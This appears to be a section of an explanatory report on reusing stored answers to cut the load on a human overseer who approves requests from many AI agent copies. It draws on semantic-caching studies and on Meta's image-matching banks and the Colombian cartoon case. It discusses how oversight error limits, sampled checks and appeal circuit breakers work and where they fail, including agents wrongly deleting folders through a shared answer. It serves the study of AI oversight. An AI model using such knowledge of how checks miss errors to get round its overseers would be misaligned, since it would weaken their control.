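Schroeder and colleagues tested vCache on 60,000 chatbot prompts, 45,000 classification questions, 150,000 web searches and a mixture of 27,500 questions. vCache's error rate stayed below the chosen limit throughout. They compared it mainly with GPTCache, an open-source cache with a single threshold. On the chatbot prompts, GPTCache with a threshold of 0.99 reused answers for 37% of questions and got 2.5% of all questions wrong. vCache with a 2% limit reused answers for 41% and got 0.5% wrong. On the classification questions, vCache did better than the other systems only at error limits above about 1.5%.

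vCache's caution reduces reuse. A version without the pessimistic adjustment reused 68% of answers on the chatbot prompts with 2.1% errors, while vCache with a 5% limit reused 54% with 2.0% errors. However, the user of the simpler version can't choose the error rate in advance.

The chatbot test also probably makes reuse look easier than it is, because it consists of 3,500 real prompts and a language model's rewordings of them, with an average of about 17 versions of each prompt.

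Cui and colleagues reran vCache on three of these benchmarks and compared it with Surplus, their successor to vCache. The table shows the results with a 1% error limit. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Questions | System | Questions answered from the store | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of reused answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | vCache | 16.4% | 0.12% | 0.7% |
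| Chatbot prompts | Surplus | 25.5% | 0.52% | 2.0% |
| Classification | vCache | 17.4% | 0.50% | 2.9% |
| Classification | Surplus | 25.5% | 0.63% | 2.5% |
| Web searches | vCache | 3.5% | 0.41% | 12% |
| Web searches | Surplus | 6.9% | 0.66% | 10% |

The limit caps wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model answers afresh. On web searches, about one in eight reused answers was wrong, but vCache stayed well within the limit because it reused so few. An operator who wants at most 1% of reused answers to be wrong has to set the limit differently.

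The figures also depend on how strictly matches are judged. When a stricter language model judged them on one ordering of the chatbot prompts, vCache's reuse fell to 3%. Cui and colleagues add that human reviewers were stricter than the benchmark's labels for web searches, so the true share of wrong answers there is probably higher than in the table.

Surplus reuses more answers partly because rewordings of a question share their records. vCache doesn't reuse a stored answer until its question has four observations of its own, and between a third and two thirds of its decisions concerned questions with fewer. Surplus also ranks questions by risk and reuses answers for the safest first, until it reaches the error limit for the whole stream of questions. This replaces the separate limit for each stored question with a limit on the average error rate across all of them. That suits a search service,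 but it would give an overseer less protection against errors concentrated in one kind of case.

MVR-cache keeps vCache's decision rule but measures similarity differently. It splits each question into parts and compares those, so a critical sentence in a review can count for more than the shared topic. Noshad and colleagues report up to 37% more reuse. In Cui and colleagues' test on web searches, the gain was only about 5%.

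### When the questions or the answers change

vCache's guarantee no longer holds when an owner gives a fleet new work, because the copies then ask different questions. Cui and colleagues simulated such a shift by sorting the classification questions by type. With a 2% limit, vCache's error rate averaged 2.3% and reached 2.9% in the worst run. A simpler method, which used the first tenth of the questions to set a fixed threshold, had an error rate of more than 11% with a 1% limit.

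Surplus stayed within its error limits, partly because it requests a fresh answer for a random fifth of the questions it would otherwise answer from the store. For every wrong answer these checks find, about four go undetected on average, so Surplus can estimate its total errors regardless of the order of the questions. An overseer would have to answer that fifth personally, which is far more than the small samples that are enough when re-asking users about phone permissions.

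Stored answers can also go out of date even when the questions stay the same. Zhou and colleagues calculated how many checked uses a system needs before it can trust a stored answer. The number is roughly ln(1/δ) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the results of a good answer and a bad one, where δ here is the accepted risk of trusting a bad answer. If a good answer fits 95% of the time, a bad one fits 75% of the time and the operator accepts a 5% risk, the system needs about 21 checks.

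A lone copy may never collect that many. Suppose it meets a situation once a week, and the company's rules change at random, every 26 weeks on average. If someone announces each change and the checks then start again, the overseer has to answer about 14 of the copy's 26 questions in an average half-year. A hundred copies that pool their checks would ask 2,600 questions in that time, and the overseer would have to answer only about 21. So sharing saves the most when one copy meets a situation too rarely to build up a record before the rules change.

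If nobody announces the change, the system has to detect it from errors. Many agent memories give successes and failures equal weight, which Zhou and colleagues show works badly when an answer becomes only partly wrong. If the answer's success rate falls from 95% to 75%, a failure should count about seven times as much as a success. With that weighting, the system detects the change after about 41 checked uses, nearly six times sooner than with equal weights. If the overseer checks one use in ten, copies will have used the answer about 410 times by then and misapplied it about 100 times.

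### An error limit on an overseer's answers

With a 1% limit, a fleet that asks 100,000 questions may get up to about 1,000 wrong answers, and the operator can't tell from the limit which answers will be wrong. Suppose 990 of the errors take a minute each to fix, and the other ten each destroy a 40-hour week of work. The minor errors waste about 17 hours in total and the serious ones waste 400, so 1% of the errors cause 96% of the lost time. Preventing half of the minor errors would almost halve the error rate but barely reduce the lost time.

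*Continuous Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026) offers an alternative to a plain error limit. Its method weighs the loss from a mismatched answer against the cost of a fresh one and reuses the stored answer only if the loss is smaller. An operator could approximate this by allowing a 1% error rate for reading files, a much lower rate for changing them, and no reuse for actions nobody can undo. A lower limit requires longer records, though, so the overseer would answer more questions about the riskier actions.

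Fresh answers also take much longer when a person gives them. In one of Schroeder and colleagues' tests, the model took about a third of a second per answer. The overseers in the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 copies took three minutes per answer, or 100 hours a day. vCache would save them about 3.5 hours a day if it reused answers as rarely as it did on web searches, and about 17 at the rate for classification questions. A fleet doing routine work may repeat questions much more often than people using a search engine do, but its owner would have to measure that.

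Overseers could instead prepare careful answers in advance and let a model decide where they apply. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) describes Krites, a system that does this with a curated set of answers. If a question falls just short of the threshold, Krites answers it in the usual way, and a language model judges afterwards whether a curated answer would have fitted. If so, later questions of that kind get the curated answer. In simulations, this raised the share of questions that received curated answers by up to 136% for chatbot prompts and 290% for searches, without increasing errors.

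The error rate then depends on the judge and on the matches that never reach it. In Cui and colleagues' tests, Krites exceeded the error limit in nine of 15 settings even though the benchmark's own labels served as the judge, presumably because Krites also accepts very close matches on similarity alone. A real judge would also make mistakes, as Claude Code's classifier does.

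## Meta's Oversight Board and the matching of posts to earlier decisions

A semantic cache has to detect when two differently worded questions mean the same thing. Social media companies often face a seemingly easier problem, because thousands of people may post the same image. Once a human reviewer has judged one copy, software can find the others and apply the same decision to them.

Content moderation is only an analogy for an overseer answering agents, since the software that removes posts doesn't pause for an answer in uncertain cases. But companies have moderated content on a very large scale for years, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has had to explain in some detail how one wrong decision spread.

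### A ruling on one post and its copies

The Oversight Board is a group of people from outside Meta who review the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta pays for it through a trust. Users who have lost an appeal to Meta can take their case to the Board, which chooses the cases it hears.

According to the bylaws published by the Oversight Board (2025), Meta must carry out a ruling within seven days unless that could break the law. It must also look for "identical content with parallel context" on its platforms and act promptly on those posts if it determines that it has the technical and operational capacity to do so. The company, then called Facebook, had already set a similar limit in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), which promised to extend rulings to other copies as far as this was feasible.

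Meta also decides which contexts are parallel. In *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions*, Bickert (2021), Meta's vice president for content policy, explained that the policy team reads the ruling and decides which posts count as identical and which contexts as parallel. The operations team then works out how to find the posts. If the Board has ordered the removal of an image, Meta may also remove another post that shares the image with the same sentiment, but not one that condemns it. Meta later described the process similarly and added that its systems can't identify every near-copy.

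Meta publishes little about the results. After a ruling in February 2021, it updated its page *Oversight Board Selects Case on a Veiled Threat Based on Religious Beliefs* (Facebook, 2020) to say that it had begun to reinstate identical posts and would treat future ones the same way. Bickert wrote that Meta could not yet say how many posts the Board's first rulings affected. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) counted 326 recommendations that Meta had answered, but her summary gave no figure for identical posts. Without one, outsiders can't tell how many posts a typical ruling affects, or whether Meta reads rulings it dislikes more narrowly.

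The Board can influence Meta's treatment of other posts through recommendations, which Meta must respond to within 60 days but need not follow. One of the Board's first cases concerned a breast cancer awareness post that Meta had removed by mistake. The Oversight Board (2024) reports that, in response to its recommendations, Meta improved its image classifiers, which kept 3,500 breast cancer posts from being removed automatically over two 30-day periods. Most of these posts presumably had different pictures from the first one, so extending the original ruling to identical posts would not have helped them.

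The Board's rulings also guide its own later decisions. Under the Board's charter, as quoted by CYRILLA, an online collection of digital rights law, earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" when the facts and policies are similar. A later panel can still decide that the old ruling doesn't fit the new post.

### How a matching bank works

Meta also applies its own reviewers' decisions to copies of an image, using what it calls Media Matching Service banks. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) sets out how these work, based on Meta's answers to the Board's questions:

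1. A reviewer identifies an image that belongs in a bank. For banks on dangerous organisations, two reviewers have to agree.
2. Software converts the image into a hash, a string of data that it can compare quickly with the hashes of other images.
3. The software checks new uploads against the bank and, if Meta chooses, existing posts as well.
4. When it finds a match, it does whatever Meta has set that bank to do. It may delete the post, add a warning screen, or leave the post alone because the bank lists harmless images.

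A bank can also show reviewers guidance on a matching post and let them decide.

Automatic deletion works well when an image breaks the rules wherever it appears. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an AI-generated image of an Indian woman that a user reported as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review, and then closed the user's appeal. Once the Board took the case, Meta removed the post and put the image in a bank. Meta then used the bank to block later copies without anyone having to report them.

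The method works less well when the caption matters. Suppose 1,000 people post a terrorist group's poster, 900 to support it and 100 to condemn it. A bank that deletes every copy would wrongly remove the 100 condemnations, which Bickert's test of parallel context would exclude even though the image is the same. Reviewers could leave those posts up if they spent a minute reading each match, but this would take nearly 17 hours. A coding agent's saved rule has the same weakness as the bank.

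### One wrong entry and 215 appeals

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, above words that Meta translated as "National Police – Republic of Colombia – Baton and Kick". A reviewer later added the image by mistake to a bank for criminal organisations. In January 2022, the software matched the user's post to the banked image, and Meta took the post down. In those 16 months, the post had received three views and no complaints.

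The Board does not explain how the image got past the two-reviewer check. Both reviewers may have made the same mistake, or Meta may not have applied the check to this image.

The user appealed. Meta rejected the appeal on the new ground that the cartoon broke its rules on violence and incitement, but later admitted that both decisions were wrong. Altogether, 215 people appealed against the removal of their copies, and 210 of them (98%) won.

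Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, saying the number would not accurately reflect the quality of the banks. The public therefore cannot calculate what share of the removed copies the appeals restored. The successful appeals restored 21% of the copies if the bank removed 1,000, but only about 2% if it removed 10,000. Meta reversed the other removals, and the penalties that came with them, only after the Board took up the case.

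### Why winning appeals didn't correct the bank

Each successful appeal restored one post. The entry stayed in the bank, so the software could go on removing other copies.

Meta's systems were supposed to flag entries with many successful appeals, and they were running on this bank. Around the time Meta removed the user's post, the systems alerted an engineering team. A month later, nobody had reviewed the entry, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for judging the image.

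The user who went to the Board must have been one of the five whose appeals failed. The Board's procedure is meant for people dissatisfied with Meta's final decision, and the 210 users who won had their posts back and no reason to continue. If the user who went to the Board had won too, the wrong entry might have stayed in the bank much longer.

The operator could have caught the error early by suspending any entry once three of its first five appeals succeeded. Because 98% of appeals over the cartoon succeeded, its entry would almost certainly have met this test after five appeals instead of 215. Assuming 5% of appeals against correct entries succeed, a correct entry has about a one in 860 chance of meeting the test. Among 100,000 correct entries with five appeals each, reviewers would have to recheck about 116, and copies of those images could spread in the meantime.

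That rule would not find the 100 condemnations in the poster example. If everyone is equally likely to appeal, only 10% of appeals would succeed, and the test would suspend the entry less than 1% of the time. Deleting the entry would also be wrong, because the 900 supporting posts would stay up. The operator would have to keep the entry but send its matches to a reviewer who reads the captions.

Appeals also depend on somebody noticing the error and caring about it. A person whose cartoon Meta removes has a reason to complain. When a copy wrongly deletes a folder because of a shared answer, the copy has no such reason, so any complaint comes from the folder's owner. The owner may not know that the copy used a stored answer, so the operator can trace the error only through a log of which answer the copy used.

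A wrong answer may also have spread beyond the system that receives the complaints. In its comment on the cartoon case, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, noted that Meta shares a database of hashes with other companies to find terrorist material (CDT, 2022). CDT could not tell whether the bank in this case included those hashes. If one company shared a wrong entry, the others would also need to know about the correction.

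### What Meta changed

The Board recommended that Meta reassess any bank entry that leads to many appeals, many of them successful. It also asked Meta to limit the time between flagging an entry and removing it, and to publish the rate of mistaken entries for each policy.

Meta partly accepted the Board's first two recommendations in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023. It said it expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an entry after a small number of successful appeals if these make up a reasonable share of the total. Reviewers then look at the image again and can also move a harmless one to an "ignore" bank, so the software leaves future copies alone. For some established banks, staff remove entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Meta would not set one time limit for all banks, because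 their policies and uses differ too much.

Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks in the form the Board wanted. It argued that the rates would give an incomplete picture, since a later step in the process may correct an earlier error. This is a fair point about the 210 people who won their appeals, but the later step didn't help those who never appealed. The rate of mistaken entries would help outsiders judge how many of those people there are.

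In November 2023, Meta marked the first recommendation complete after setting up a working group to standardise how teams manage banks (Meta, 2023). The Board had asked Meta to confirm publicly that reassessment was active in every bank that targets violations, but Meta promised this only "where applicable". Meta classed the time limit as long-term work and did not expect to have news on it until the third quarter of 2024.

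By 2025, Meta had apparently built more of what the Board wanted. In a later case on symbols used by dangerous organisations, the Board asked for a tool to flag sudden rises in wrongful removals, and cited the system Meta had created after the cartoon decision as a model. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it would keep using its existing system to flag banks that may be producing false matches, and was still assessing the request about symbols. This is encouraging, but Meta also had an alert system in 2022, and the failure came after the alert. It would be more useful to know how long staff now take to remove a wrong entry.

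The same report mentions a company-wide move away from automated detection and towards user reports. If this extends to the banks, a wrong entry will lead to fewer removals, but people will have to report more of the harmful posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is also starting to use more advanced AI for enforcement. Such a system might distinguish a post that condemns an image from one that supports it, but it would also make errors of judgement that don't occur in hash matching.

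### When a rule costs less than separate decisions

Whether to store a decision depends on how many cases it will cover. The legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit, settles most of the question in advance. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves more of it to whoever judges the case. Kaplow argued that rules usually take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules suit situations that come up often.

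A simplified version of the argument gives a break-even point. Suppose a rule costs F to write and a separate decision costs c. Misapplying the rule costs m per case, averaged over all cases, including those where the rule fits. For N cases, separate decisions cost N × c and the rule costs F + N × m, so the rule is cheaper when

N > F / (c − m).

If m is at least as large as c, the rule is never worth using, however many cases there are. This assumes that separate decisions are always right. If overseers make mistakes too, m should include only the additional harm the rule causes.

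Suppose a company's overseer needs two hours to write a rule about which folders agents may delete, and three minutes to answer each request separately. The rule is wrong in 1% of cases and each error takes an hour to repair, so m, the average repair time per case, is 0.6 minutes. The rule starts to save time after 120/(3 − 0.6), or 50 cases.

Now add a rare error in which a copy deletes the only record of a 40-hour week of work, or 2,400 minutes.

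| How often the severe error happens | m, in minutes per case | Cases before the rule pays |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.6 | 50 |
| Once in 10,000 cases | 0.84 | 56 |
| Once in 2,000 cases | 1.8 | 100 |
| Once in 1,000 cases | 3.0 | It never pays |

At one severe error per 1,000 requests, the rule would save the overseer 500 hours over 10,000 requests. But ten weeks of work, or 400 hours, would be lost, and repairing the ordinary errors would take another 100 hours. These losses would cancel the savings, so the overseer's two hours of writing would be wasted.

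As with the school bus tests, a short trial could easily miss this. A trial on 200 requests would contain no severe error 82% of the time. In those cases, the operator would conclude that the rule had already returned four times what went into it.

For a matching bank, m also depends on how quickly complaints lead to a correction. Suppose two reviewers spend three minutes each on an entry, 1% of entries are wrong, and each entry matches 1,000 posts. If we count the harm of each wrongful removal as five hours of lost work, m is 3 minutes and the bank never saves time over separate reviews. If staff delete a wrong entry after its first ten removals, m falls to 0.03 minutes, and the bank saves time from the third copy of an image onwards.

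This kind of correction comes too late for the owner of a deleted folder. The overseer could instead spend another hour writing an exception that requires copies to ask about any folder whose contents the build can't recreate. If the exception covers a tenth of requests and catches all the severe errors, each request takes 0.84 minutes on average, including the overseer's answers, and the rule starts to save time overall after about 83 cases.
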